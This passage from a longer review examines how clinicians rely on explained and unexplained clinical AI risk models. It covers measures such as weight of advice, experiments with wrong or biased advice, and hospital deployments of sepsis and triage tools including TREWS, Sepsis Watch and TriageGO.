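In a typical experiment, clinicians make a decision, see the model's output and decide again. For yes-or-no decisions, researchers can count how often people who disagree with the model switch to its answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) calls this the switch rate and defines over-reliance as the switch rate when the model is wrong. It defines under-reliance as the share of disagreements in which the model is right but the person does not switch.

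For numbers, such as a risk or a dose, the usual measure is weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the model's estimate:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − model's estimate)

Suppose a nurse puts the example patient's risk at 20% and then sees the model's estimate of 50%.

| Nurse's final estimate | Weight of advice | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
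| 10% | −0.33 | Moved away from the model |
| 20% | 0 | Did not move |
| 35% | 0.5 | Moved halfway |
| 50% | 1 | Adopted the model's estimate |
| 60% | 1.33 | Went past the model's estimate |

Campagner and colleagues (2026) give a version of the formula that ignores minus signs. It would score the nurse who moved from 20% to 10% at 0.33, as if the nurse had moved a third of the way towards the model's estimate. Both versions give erratic scores when the clinician's first estimate is close to the model's. A nurse who began at 48% and ended at 54% would score 3. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians to estimate the age of a foetus. To avoid this problem, they left out cases in which the first estimate was within a week of the model's.

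Weight of advice measures how much the model influenced a clinician, but not whether the influence was good. Nicolson and colleagues therefore also checked whether the model's estimate was closer to the truth than the clinician's first one. They counted reliance as appropriate when clinicians moved towards a model estimate that was closer, or kept their first estimate when the model's was not.

This rule is harder to apply to a risk model, because the model estimates a probability but each patient either deteriorates or does not. If a nurse estimates a 20% risk of deterioration, the model estimates 50% and the patient stays well, the rule counts the model's estimate as worse, even though half of such patients may deteriorate. Determining which estimate was better requires outcomes from a large number of patients.

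Over-reliance percentages may not be comparable between studies either, because studies can use different denominators. Suppose a clinician disagrees with the model in 30 of 100 cases, the model is wrong in 10 of those 30, and the clinician switches to the model's answer in 4 of those 10. Over-reliance is 40% (4 of 10) as *Adjust for Trust* defines it, but 4% as a share of all cases, which is how Nicolson and colleagues reported it.

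Asking clinicians to decide before they see the model's output may affect a study's result, because someone who has already committed to an answer may be less willing to change it. On a ward, the alert often arrives before the nurse has formed an opinion.

### Experiments with patient records

*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*, the report of an expert group convened by the UK medicines regulator, describes a pilot study in which eight clinicians judged whether each of ten synthetic patients was at high or low risk of a heart attack. They then saw a neural network's prediction and its confidence, along with several kinds of explanation, including LIME and counterfactuals. The network was wrong about two patients, rating one's risk too high and the other's too low. The paper reports that trust and accuracy increased overall, but that over-reliance was a safety concern.

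An increase in accuracy doesn't show that the clinicians used the model wisely. Before they saw its output, most of them were right about six patients (all five at high risk and one at low risk). The network was right about eight and wrong about two, both of whom most clinicians had judged correctly. A clinician who started with the majority's judgments and then copied the network every time would have gone from six correct answers to eight, while changing two correct answers to wrong ones. The pilot also had no condition in which clinicians saw the prediction without an explanation, so it can't show whether the explanations contributed anything.

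He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction alone in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. Their model recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes rather than predicting risk, but it uses patient records similar to those used by risk models. Four junior and four senior clinicians chose doses for 40 patients under three conditions, at least a week apart. The error is the average difference between the clinicians' doses and those that a panel of three specialists recommended.

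| Condition | Average error (insulin units) | Confidence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The total improvement, from 1.14 to 0.89, was statistically significant, but neither step was significant by itself. The share of doses close to the panel's, meaning a change in the same direction and within 20%, rose from 81.9% with the recommendation alone to 84.8% with the explanation, but this difference was not significant either. All participants saw the conditions in the same order, so part of the gain may have come from seeing the same patients for a third time.

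Only the junior clinicians became significantly more accurate. The senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed, but their confidence increased too.

He and colleagues explained the dosing model with Shapley-based attributions that score pairs of inputs as well as single inputs. Doctors then helped them add constraints to make the explanations fit medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's insulin had been halved and their blood glucose had risen. The original explanation gave this combination a negative effect on the next dose, and the constrained explanation gave it a positive effect. The constraints changed the explanation but not the dosing model, so they could hide a bad reason that the model actually used. Specialists judged 74.3% of the items in the final explanations fully correct, up from 52.5% before, but they were judging whether the items made medical sense, not whether they were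 faithful to the model.

### Estimating gestational age from ultrasound

Nicolson and colleagues' experiment gives the most detailed account of how reliance varies from person to person, though it concerns medical imaging rather than a clinical risk model. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar in the UK estimated gestational age (how far a pregnancy has progressed) from 65 ultrasound images of foetal heads. They did this unaided, then with the model's prediction, and then with the prediction and an explanation, with at least 24 hours between stages.

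The model compares parts of the image with parts of its training images and shows the matching regions as its explanation, on the principle that "this looks like that". The explanation is intrinsic rather than post hoc because the model uses this comparison to make its estimate.

| Measure | Unaided | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
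| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Time per image (seconds) | Not comparable | 17.2 | 19.6 |

The prediction significantly reduced the average error. Between the last two columns, only the small rise in confidence was significant. But ten people are too few to rule out a useful effect. Their individual results are compatible with anything from an average improvement of about 4.5 days to an average worsening of about 1.7 days.

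Individual results also varied widely around the average. With explanations, six participants became more accurate, two of them by 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%. Another said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought"; that participant's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error grew by 4.4 days.

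Losing interest hurt clinicians' accuracy, because the model alone had an average error of only 9.4 days and they would have done better on average by copying it. In the final stage, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. This is understandable because sonographers normally date a pregnancy by measuring structures, not by judging an image by eye. A less accurate model could have produced the opposite pattern.

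No characteristic known beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted which participants would benefit, but those who later said the explanations had helped them tended to improve. Nagendran and colleagues' 2023 experiment on prescribing found no link between such ratings and behaviour. The newer study tested many characteristics in ten people, so the link it found could be due to chance.

### Explanations written by language models

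A language model can turn an attribution or a diagnosis into fluent text, which may make a wrong answer more convincing. Orson Xu of Columbia University led an experiment on this, published in 2026, in which nearly 800 people, both members of the public and primary care physicians, diagnosed skin diseases with AI help. Like the ultrasound study, it used images rather than a risk model.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that when the AI was right, language-model explanations improved the public's accuracy the most, by about 13%. But the public also trusted these explanations when they were wrong. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing, and that incorrect AI assistance did not mislead the clinicians. According to Columbia DBMI, however, clinical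 training greatly reduces the misleading effect of incorrect AI assistance but does not remove it.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar weakness outside medicine, in an experiment with reasoning puzzles. People who saw language-model explanations agreed with 84.2% of the AI's correct predictions but recovered from only 16.2% of its incorrect ones. For people who saw the AI's predicted probability, the figures were 75.8% and 37.5%.

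Which display leads to more correct answers depends on how often the AI is right. On these figures, the probability display gains 21.3 percentage points in accuracy when the AI is wrong and loses 8.4 when it is right, so it would do better overall if the AI were right less than about 72% of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the experiment found no statistical evidence that either display improved accuracy beyond the prediction alone.

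### Earlier experiments with wrong advice

Nicolson and colleagues cite two earlier studies. In a 2021 experiment by Jacobs and colleagues on choosing antidepressants, explanations of incorrect recommendations made clinicians' treatment decisions worse. In 2023 research by Gaube and colleagues on X-rays, explanations helped clinicians who were not specialists in the task but did not significantly help specialists.

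A larger experiment tested a deliberately biased model. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure, and biased predictions with explanations reduced their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The drop shows that the explanations were not an adequate safeguard, but it combines their effect with that of the biased predictions, so it doesn't show that the explanations themselves reduced accuracy.

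*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) suggests one reason. The researchers recorded where physicians looked during simulations in which an AI gave safe or unsafe recommendations. Physicians paid more attention to the unsafe recommendations than to the safe ones, but they paid no more attention to any of the four types of explanation when the advice was unsafe. They seem to have noticed something odd about the advice without turning to the explanation to find out what was wrong. Their ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate with how long they looked at them.

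In interviews for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, one participant expected to open an explanation only if the model's risk estimate conflicted with their own. A hospital that relies on this expectation and shows explanations only on request may find that few clinicians open them. Clinicians who open explanations only when they disagree with the model would also get no help when they and the model had made the same mistake.

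### Comparisons between explanation methods

None of these experiments compared the effects of SHAP, LIME, counterfactuals and a transparent model on the same clinical decisions. He and colleagues tested one attribution method, and the UK pilot showed clinicians several kinds of explanation together, so it can't separate their effects. Clinicians prefer SHAP charts, but there is therefore no evidence that SHAP leads to better decisions. Brown and colleagues came closest, finding that attributions changed nurses' and physicians' lists of important inputs the most, but they did not ask participants for treatment decisions.

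*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* describes a 2024 radiography experiment by Prinster and colleagues that compared two broad types of explanation. Radiologists who saw which features of an image mattered were more accurate than those who saw typical examples. They were also more receptive to the AI's advice, which is an advantage only when the advice is good.

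*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) studied 26 people and found that attributions did not improve their decisions on tabular data or text. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians about text, visual and combined explanations. The physicians preferred a report combined with a box around the abnormal area, but half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across all the explanation types tested.

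Transparent models have had the least testing. More than 80% of the 31 evaluations that Gambetti and colleagues reviewed used post hoc methods such as SHAP or Grad-CAM, which highlights areas of an image. Comparing a points score with an explained black box is also difficult because the two models make different predictions. A study could avoid this problem by using the same explainable boosting machine for every clinician. Some would see the model's own terms, others would see SHAP values or counterfactuals, and a control group would see only the risk. Any difference in their decisions would then come from the explanation.

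### Persuasion or checking

One of the two main accounts of why people over-rely on explained predictions is that a list of reasons makes any prediction look better supported. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) draws on clinical research that fits this account. It reports that almost all types of explanation have changed how much weight clinicians give AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect.

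The other account is that an explanation helps only when the reader can check it. Suppose SHAP attributes 20 of the 50 percentage points to the example patient's lactate. A nurse who knows that the laboratory mixed up two samples can see that the prediction depends on a misleading value. So can a doctor who knows that the patient has just had a seizure, which can briefly raise lactate. But if the readings are correct and the model overestimates their danger, every item in the explanation is true and alarming, and none of them shows the reader the error. LIME's explanation of the heart-attack model's false alarm was of this kind, since the patient really was over 75 and had an irregular heartbeat.

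If explanations only persuade clinicians, they should increase agreement with right and wrong predictions by similar amounts. If they also help clinicians check the model's predictions, they should reduce agreement with wrong ones when clinicians can see the error.

The skin disease experiment fits fairly well with the idea that an explanation's effect depends on whether people can check it. Members of the public could not judge the medical reasons and trusted them whether they were right or wrong, while physicians were much harder to mislead. But the physicians could diagnose the disease from the pictures themselves, so they may have resisted wrong advice without checking the explanation.

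He and colleagues tested more directly whether the quality of explanations matters. In ten cases they kept the model's recommended dose but secretly shuffled the explanation, so that its numbers were matched to the wrong inputs. The benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior doctors, which suggests that the mere presence of an explanation was not enough to persuade them.

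This result shows that the content of the explanations mattered, but not that the doctors checked it successfully. The study's measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so some of the fall may reflect doctors reasonably becoming less confident when the explanations made no sense. The test also paired bad explanations with the model's usual recommendations, so it doesn't show how doctors respond to a good explanation of a bad recommendation.

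The antidepressant and respiratory failure experiments are harder to reconcile with the simple idea that explanations let clinicians check a model's advice, because trained clinicians still followed wrong advice. Expertise may not help if the error is not visible in the explanation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 57 studies, describes a more encouraging experiment that mixed correct and incorrect recommendations. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. Yet the review also lists that experiment among three that reported over-reliance or related biases, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

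Both accounts are probably partly right. An explanation tends to persuade unless the reader has the knowledge and time to check it and the error is visible. Consistent with this, Nicolson and colleagues cite research in which prompts that made people examine explanations reduced over-reliance. A direct test would vary both whether the prediction was wrong and whether the error was visible in the explanation.

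The correctness of the advice seems to matter more consistently than the explanation. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, another scoping review, examined four commonly studied factors: clinicians' attitudes to AI, their expertise, explainability and whether the AI was correct. Attitudes and correctness had the most consistent effects. Only five of the reviewed studies measured clinicians' performance, decisions and attitudes together, so most could not show why performance had changed.

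### Accuracy on similar past cases

A screen can show how often the model was right about similar cases instead of explaining how it reached a prediction. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Predictions* (2025) with 272 US adults recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. Participants used details such as age, education and working hours to judge whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. The task was not medical, and the participants were not recruited as clinicians.

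The advice came from a random forest that was 80% accurate. The researchers grouped similar people by training a decision tree to predict when the forest would be wrong. Each end point of the tree formed a group, and the screen showed the forest's accuracy for that group, such as 82.5%. The tree was only 66% accurate at predicting the forest's errors.

Each participant made 40 decisions, and the forest was wrong in eight of them. In four, the forest's confidence and its accuracy on similar people were both below 80%, which was a useful warning. In the other four, both were misleadingly high. The table shows average scores and the odds of following the forest's prediction, relative to people who saw only the prediction. An odds ratio above 1 means people were more likely to follow the prediction, and an asterisk marks a significant difference.

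| Display | Average score | Forest right | Forest wrong, low figure shown | Forest wrong, high figure shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy (always 80%) | 79.6% | 1.3* | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | 2.1* | 0.6* | 2.8* |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 2.2* | 0.6* | 1.9* |

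People who saw either case-specific display scored significantly higher than those with no AI, and they were less likely to follow wrong advice when the reliability figure was low. When the figure was misleadingly high, they were more likely to follow wrong advice than people who saw only the prediction, so a reliability figure can cause over-reliance just as an explanation can.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) applies the results of a 272-person experiment, evidently the same one, to physicians. It concludes that information about similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The table supports this only when that information is compared with the confidence display, and the difference was not significant.

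Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, feedback that clinicians often do not get. Even with it, clinicians may be slow to adjust. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. The researchers think the physicians probably assumed that the system had already been validated.

For a clinical risk model, the display would need a different design. A well-calibrated risk of 50% already means that about half of the patients with that score have the outcome. Information about similar patients adds to the score only when the model is less accurate for a group that the clinician can recognise. For example, the model might give a risk of 50% to patients who had just had a seizure, when only 20% of such patients had deteriorated in the past. A doctor could not learn that 20% figure from the risk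 score or its SHAP values.

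## Explained and unexplained models in use in hospitals

Hospital staff have adopted some risk models that explain their predictions and others that give almost no explanation. In interviews, staff said they came to trust a model mainly by seeing it predict correctly and hearing colleagues vouch for it. But some doctors wanted reasons, particularly when a patient with a high risk score looked well.

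### What the clinician sees

The NEWS2 chart itself explains how a patient's score is calculated. Three newer systems show less about how they reach their results. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) evaluates TriageGO, which recommends a triage level to emergency nurses in the United States. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with users of TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), a sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins University. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes Sepsis Watch, a neural network that Duke University Hospital introduced in its emergency department in November 2018.

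| System | What the clinician sees | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| NEWS2 | Points for each observation, and the total | As soon as the nurse has scored the observations |
| TriageGO | A recommended level from 1 to 5, with reasons in words | Within seconds |
| TREWS | An alert, the inputs and their values, and stars beside the most important | In real time, once the patient shows a sign of organ dysfunction |
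| Sepsis Watch | A coloured card for each patient, without reasons | Risk updated every hour; check for existing sepsis every 5 minutes |

A fifth system, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, is an authorised sepsis test. All 30 clinicians in Watson and colleagues' study preferred its SHAP screen. The study measured how clinicians read the screen and did not measure whether they treated patients sooner.

### TriageGO

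TriageGO uses only what a nurse can find out when a patient arrives: age, sex, how they arrived, vital signs, main complaint and existing medical problems. It estimates the patient's risk of dying or needing intensive care, of needing emergency surgery, and of being admitted to hospital. If either of the first two risks is high enough, it recommends level 1 or 2, the most urgent levels. Otherwise, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the chance of admission. The software turns each patient's SHAP values into plain language, and the nurse can choose a different level.

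Levin and colleagues compared the 180 days before and after three emergency departments introduced TriageGO, covering 170,723 visits. The share of patients in the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the share in level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The number in the two most urgent levels hardly changed (22,769 before and 22,721 after). The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the researchers attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool.

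The researchers also argue that shorter stays made room for the 9.6% increase in patients in the second period. But the three departments introduced TriageGO between May 2021 and April 2023, when the pandemic was changing who went to hospital. Some of the extra low-urgency patients may have been people with minor problems who had previously stayed away. Several of the researchers work for Danaher, the company behind TriageGO. The effect of the explanations can't be separated from that of the recommendations, because the nurses who received a recommendation also received the reasons for it.

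### TREWS

TREWS selects which inputs to star by replacing one value at a time with the population average and measuring how much the risk changes. This resembles Occlusion-1, the simple attribution method that Rago and colleagues tested. If half of all patients have each feature in the invented model, replacing the example patient's lactate or respiratory rate with the average lowers the risk by 15 percentage points, and replacing age lowers it by 2.5. Lactate and respiratory rate would get stars, but the screen would not show the 15-point changes or the combined effect of the two readings.

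Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of them, compared with the response rates of 6% to 45% that Henry and colleagues report for most such systems. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they judged.

*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes Adams and colleagues' study of more than 590,000 hospital visits. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* reports that patients received antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner with TREWS.

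The mortality figure compares patients whose alerts got a fast response with patients whose alerts got none, and patients were not randomly assigned to these groups. A ward with enough staff to answer an alert quickly probably also gives better care in other ways. Statistical adjustment can reduce this problem, but only for differences that researchers have measured. Even if acting on the alert accounted for all 3.3 points, the stars may not have contributed.

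### Sepsis Watch

Duke's clinical leaders gave interpretability a low priority. Sepsis has many causes, but the treatment protocol is largely the same for all of them, so the leaders expected little benefit from knowing why the model raised an alert. They cared more about how many alerts were correct. An alert was also only a prompt to look at the patient, who went on the treatment list only after the attending physician had independently confirmed sepsis.

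A nurse from the rapid response team, which treats deteriorating patients throughout the hospital, monitors the cards on a tablet. A black card means the patient already meets the criteria for sepsis, and red, orange and yellow cards mean high, medium and low risk. For each black or red card, the nurse reads the patient's record and phones the emergency physician. In tests before the launch, about 14 patients a day met the criteria and another 7 were at high risk.

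The hospital sent alerts to these nurses because earlier automated alerts, including those from the original NEWS, had tired frontline staff without improving outcomes. In *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) cite an evaluation of NEWS by Bedoya and colleagues, who report its "minimal impact" in their title. The nurses interviewed by Sandhu's team had used NEWS and overwhelmingly preferred Sepsis Watch, which they considered more accurate and better presented. The hospital where Henry and colleagues interviewed TREWS users had also previously used a simpler tool, a sepsis rule that anyone could check, and every clinician they interviewed preferred TREWS. One physician called the old alert "irritating" because it kept prompting for another lactate test after the doctor had ruled out sepsis.

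The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which helped build Sepsis Watch, states that the hospital system has doubled its compliance with the three-hour sepsis treatment standard since the launch. It can't have doubled from the baseline that Sendak and colleagues published, because 50.9% of emergency patients with sepsis already got antibiotics, a lactate test and a blood culture within three hours, and twice that is more than 100%. The institute uses the figures Duke reports to the US government, which presumably cover different patients or more steps of treatment.

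### One triage encounter

Suppose the example patient arrives at an emergency department that uses TriageGO. The patient is over 75, is short of breath and takes 28 breaths a minute. According to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, a triage nurse has three to five minutes to assess each patient, so we assume four.

1. The nurse asks what is wrong and about existing illnesses, measures the vital signs and types everything into the record.
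2. The software calculates the three risks and the SHAP values and displays a recommended level. Levin and colleagues say this takes seconds, so we can allow three.
3. The nurse reads the explanation. The two doctors whom Bergomi and colleagues timed spent 17 seconds on a SHAP chart, and a short text may take about as long.
4. The nurse chooses a level.

| Step | Time | Share of four minutes |
|---|---|---|
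| Computing the recommendation and explanation | 3 seconds | 1% |
| Reading the explanation | 17 seconds | 7% |
| Everything else: questions, measurements, typing and the decision | 220 seconds | 92% |

These estimates come from different settings, but they would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion that collecting the data takes longest. Counting the patient's breaths for half a minute takes longer than computing and reading the explanation together. Connecting the monitor to the record, so that the nurse has fewer numbers to type, would probably save more time than changing the explanation method, unless that method is very slow. KernelSHAP averaged 32 seconds in Fah and colleagues' dementia study, and at that speed the nurse would wait for the explanation almost twice as long as it took to read.

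A nurse at triage usually has no lactate result, so the invented model could not give this patient's full risk. If the software assumed a normal lactate, it would calculate a risk of 20% and give no alert. The true result, once available, would raise the calculated risk to 50%. TriageGO avoids this delay by not using laboratory results, but it has less information about the patient.

After triage, the longest delays come from waiting for people. Sepsis Watch updates its risk score every hour, so a change in the patient's condition can't affect the score for half an hour on average. The nurse then has to read the record and reach a doctor. *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, which followed emergency physicians through 20 shifts, found that a typical phone task lasted 1.1 minutes. But one Duke nurse said that when the doctor was busy with an emergency, it could take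 an hour or two to get through. Clinicians recorded a judgement within an hour for 53% of TREWS alerts, in one to three hours for 20%, and after more than three hours for 16%. They never judged the remaining 11%.

### Use over a shift

If doctors have to open a tool, they need to fit it in around their other work. The physicians in the workflow study already spent 34% of their shifts at a computer and 27% with patients.

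A 2026 trial in *Nature Medicine* tested Shaked, a tool that uses several large language models to suggest diagnoses and treatments, over four weeks in a busy emergency department. Shaked is not a risk model, but its users face the same time pressure as users of risk models. Yesil (2026) reports in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* that the trial covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use fell from 68% to 30% during the study.

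Each extra hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open Shaked by 28%. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 70% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for 39% after four hours and 14% after eight. Yesil attributes this to fatigue, which may explain the decline within a shift. A decline over four weeks needs another explanation, because doctors start each shift rested. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which cases it helped with. Doctors remained much more likely to use it for radiology consultations.

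The trial found no difference in length of stay, which was 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes faster with Shaked, but the difference was not statistically significant. The developers had claimed larger gains in Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026), where they said the tool had cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialists by 25 minutes. Those figures did not come from the trial, and the developers may have measured different intervals.

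Doctors used Shaked less over time despite its high accuracy, and the same would probably happen with an explanation that took an extra click to open. Doctors might need the explanation most at the end of a long shift, when they are tired and least likely to notice a wrong prediction without it.

### What built trust

Between October 2018 and April 2019, Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months. None of them fully understood the model. Some thought it checked each measurement against a fixed threshold, as the old alert had done, when it combined many measurements into a learned risk score. The clinicians did not think that understanding the reasons for a particular alert would change their decisions, and they had little time to look at which inputs mattered most.

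The clinicians had learned what to expect from TREWS by watching how it behaved with different kinds of patients. Many also relied on other people's judgement. Some had started using it because a colleague or head of department recommended it, and others wanted to see a study in patients like their own. The clinicians valued being able to question the developers and adjust how sensitive the alerts were.

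Experience with the model also mattered at Duke, but it differed between nurses and physicians. Sandhu and colleagues interviewed eight rapid response nurses and seven emergency physicians in early 2019. The nurses trusted Sepsis Watch. They had seen it identify patients who later arrived in their unit with sepsis, and the project team gave them figures on its success. The physicians mostly experienced it as a phone call that interrupted their work, often about a patient they were already treating. They remembered false alarms and patients it had missed, and several asked for feedback on cases the model had caught and they had not. Three of the nurses and one of the physicians had helped develop the system, which may account for some of the difference.

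Nurses can judge a model's accuracy only partly from experience. At Duke's rate of 7 high-risk patients a day, a nurse working 12-hour shifts would see about 35 red cards in ten shifts. A nurse who found out what happened to those patients could roughly estimate how often a red card is right. But the nurse would not learn how many patients with yellow cards later developed sepsis, because nurses have no reason to follow them up.

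The lack of explanations did cause problems at Duke. Physicians asked the nurses why a patient who did not look septic had a red card, and the nurses could not tell them. Nurses also delayed some calls until more results appeared in the record, because they were uncomfortable phoning a doctor with so little information. A list of reasons might have helped them call sooner, though some were waiting for facts about the patient that an explanation could not have given them.

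TREWS users may have cared less about reasons because they could check the alert at the bedside. At clinicians' request, the developers set TREWS to alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction. Sepsis Watch predicts sepsis up to four hours ahead, when the patient may still look well. If this is why the two groups differed, explanations matter most for the earliest warnings, which are also the hardest to confirm. But TREWS users had the list of inputs and the stars, and they may have relied on these more than they realised.

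One Duke physician noticed a possible flaw in Sepsis Watch without an explanation of its scores. The physician complained that ordering blood cultures for a patient reliably led to a call from the Sepsis Watch nurse an hour later. The model's inputs included tests and treatments that doctors order when they suspect sepsis, so the alerts may have reflected the physician's own suspicion. Feature attributions for a few of these patients could have shown whether the order itself was raising the score.

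More recent interviews suggest that clinicians want different information from what developers usually offer. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use the output, when it was relevant and what to do next. The clinicians also tried systems out to learn how they behaved, much as the TREWS users had.

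A SHAP chart can show that lactate added 20 points to the example patient's risk, but not whether to repeat the test, call a doctor or start antibiotics. NEWS2 comes with an instruction for each range of scores, which may be as useful to a nurse as seeing the points. Mingels and Penders also found that clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to their institutions, yet had little support when a system was uncertain or wrong.

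Clinicians still complain about a lack of transparency. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of healthcare professionals' views, lists opaque algorithms as one reason for distrust of sepsis alerts, along with false alarms, alert fatigue and complexity. Interviews are not a reliable way to rank these reasons, because people often don't know what has influenced them. Both sepsis studies also interviewed volunteers at hospitals where the system was already in regular use, and clinicians who had stopped paying attention to the alerts were probably less likely to take part.

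Both hospitals also worked hard to win staff over. Duke staff spent about 8,000 hours on Sepsis Watch. The hospital trained nurses in person, and in the last four weeks before the launch, clinicians rather than developers promoted the system to their colleagues. The team avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and called Sepsis Watch a tool. A hospital that bought the same model and installed it without this work might get a very different response from staff.

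### Separating the explanation from the rest of the system

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that clinicians assessed 89% of TREWS alerts, while in 2023 staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial system. This gap is hard to attribute to any one feature because, as the paper notes, the two systems had different training data, prediction targets, settings and institutional support. The paper suggests that TREWS probably succeeded in large part because nurses and intensive care doctors helped design it.

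Epic's model was also less useful than it first appeared. It reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients, but 53% when researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Doctors can easily ignore an alert that arrives after they already suspect sepsis, even if it includes a good explanation.

The route an alert takes can matter as much as its content. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes an emergency department where nurses received the alerts and passed about 55% of them to physicians. Patients whose alerts they passed on were more likely to get antibiotics in time, and mortality fell after the department introduced the system. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of an AI alert that automatically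 summoned the rapid response team in another hospital system. The team responded to more patients, and fewer inpatients died. No explanation could have influenced the decision to call the team, because the software made it. Neither result proves that the alerts saved lives, since care may have improved for other reasons.

A trial could isolate the effect of explanations by giving every ward the same model and alerts, and randomly choosing which wards also see the reasons. Randomising individual alerts would be simpler, but nurses who learned from the explained alerts would apply that knowledge to the unexplained ones. Sendak and colleagues had a similar worry about randomising Sepsis Watch itself, because a small group of trained nurses would have looked after patients both with and without it. So they used a before-and-after comparison instead, and suggested a later trial that would randomise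 whole sites.

Such a trial would need to be very large to detect an effect on deaths. Of the 1,377 patients who developed sepsis in Duke's emergency department between March and August 2018, before the launch, 8.9% died in hospital. If adding explanations lowered this by one percentage point, an unusually large effect for a change to a screen, a trial would need about 12,000 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting it. At Duke's rate, recruiting them would take nearly nine years, and randomising whole wards would take longer still. Researchers could get an answer much sooner by measuring how quickly clinicians respond to correct alerts and how often they dismiss false ones.

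## Using explanations to audit a risk model

Hospitals and developers audit risk models for three purposes. They look for faults in what a model has learned before anyone uses it. When someone disputes a prediction, a reviewer has to reconstruct that one case. Once the model is in use, hospitals and developers compare groups of patients over months or years to see whether it works less well for some groups.

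| Audit task | Explanation that fits | What the explanation has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults before use | The terms of a transparent model, or attributions for many patients, followed by test runs on altered records | Every input and every kind of patient, including those with low scores |
| Reviewing one disputed case | Each input's contribution for that patient, and a counterfactual for each disputed value | The model version and data in use at the time |
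| Monitoring groups over time | Attributions pooled by group, alongside error rates by group | The same baseline and settings in every period |

### How a model learned that asthma was protective

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared models for predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method learned readable rules, including the surprising rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

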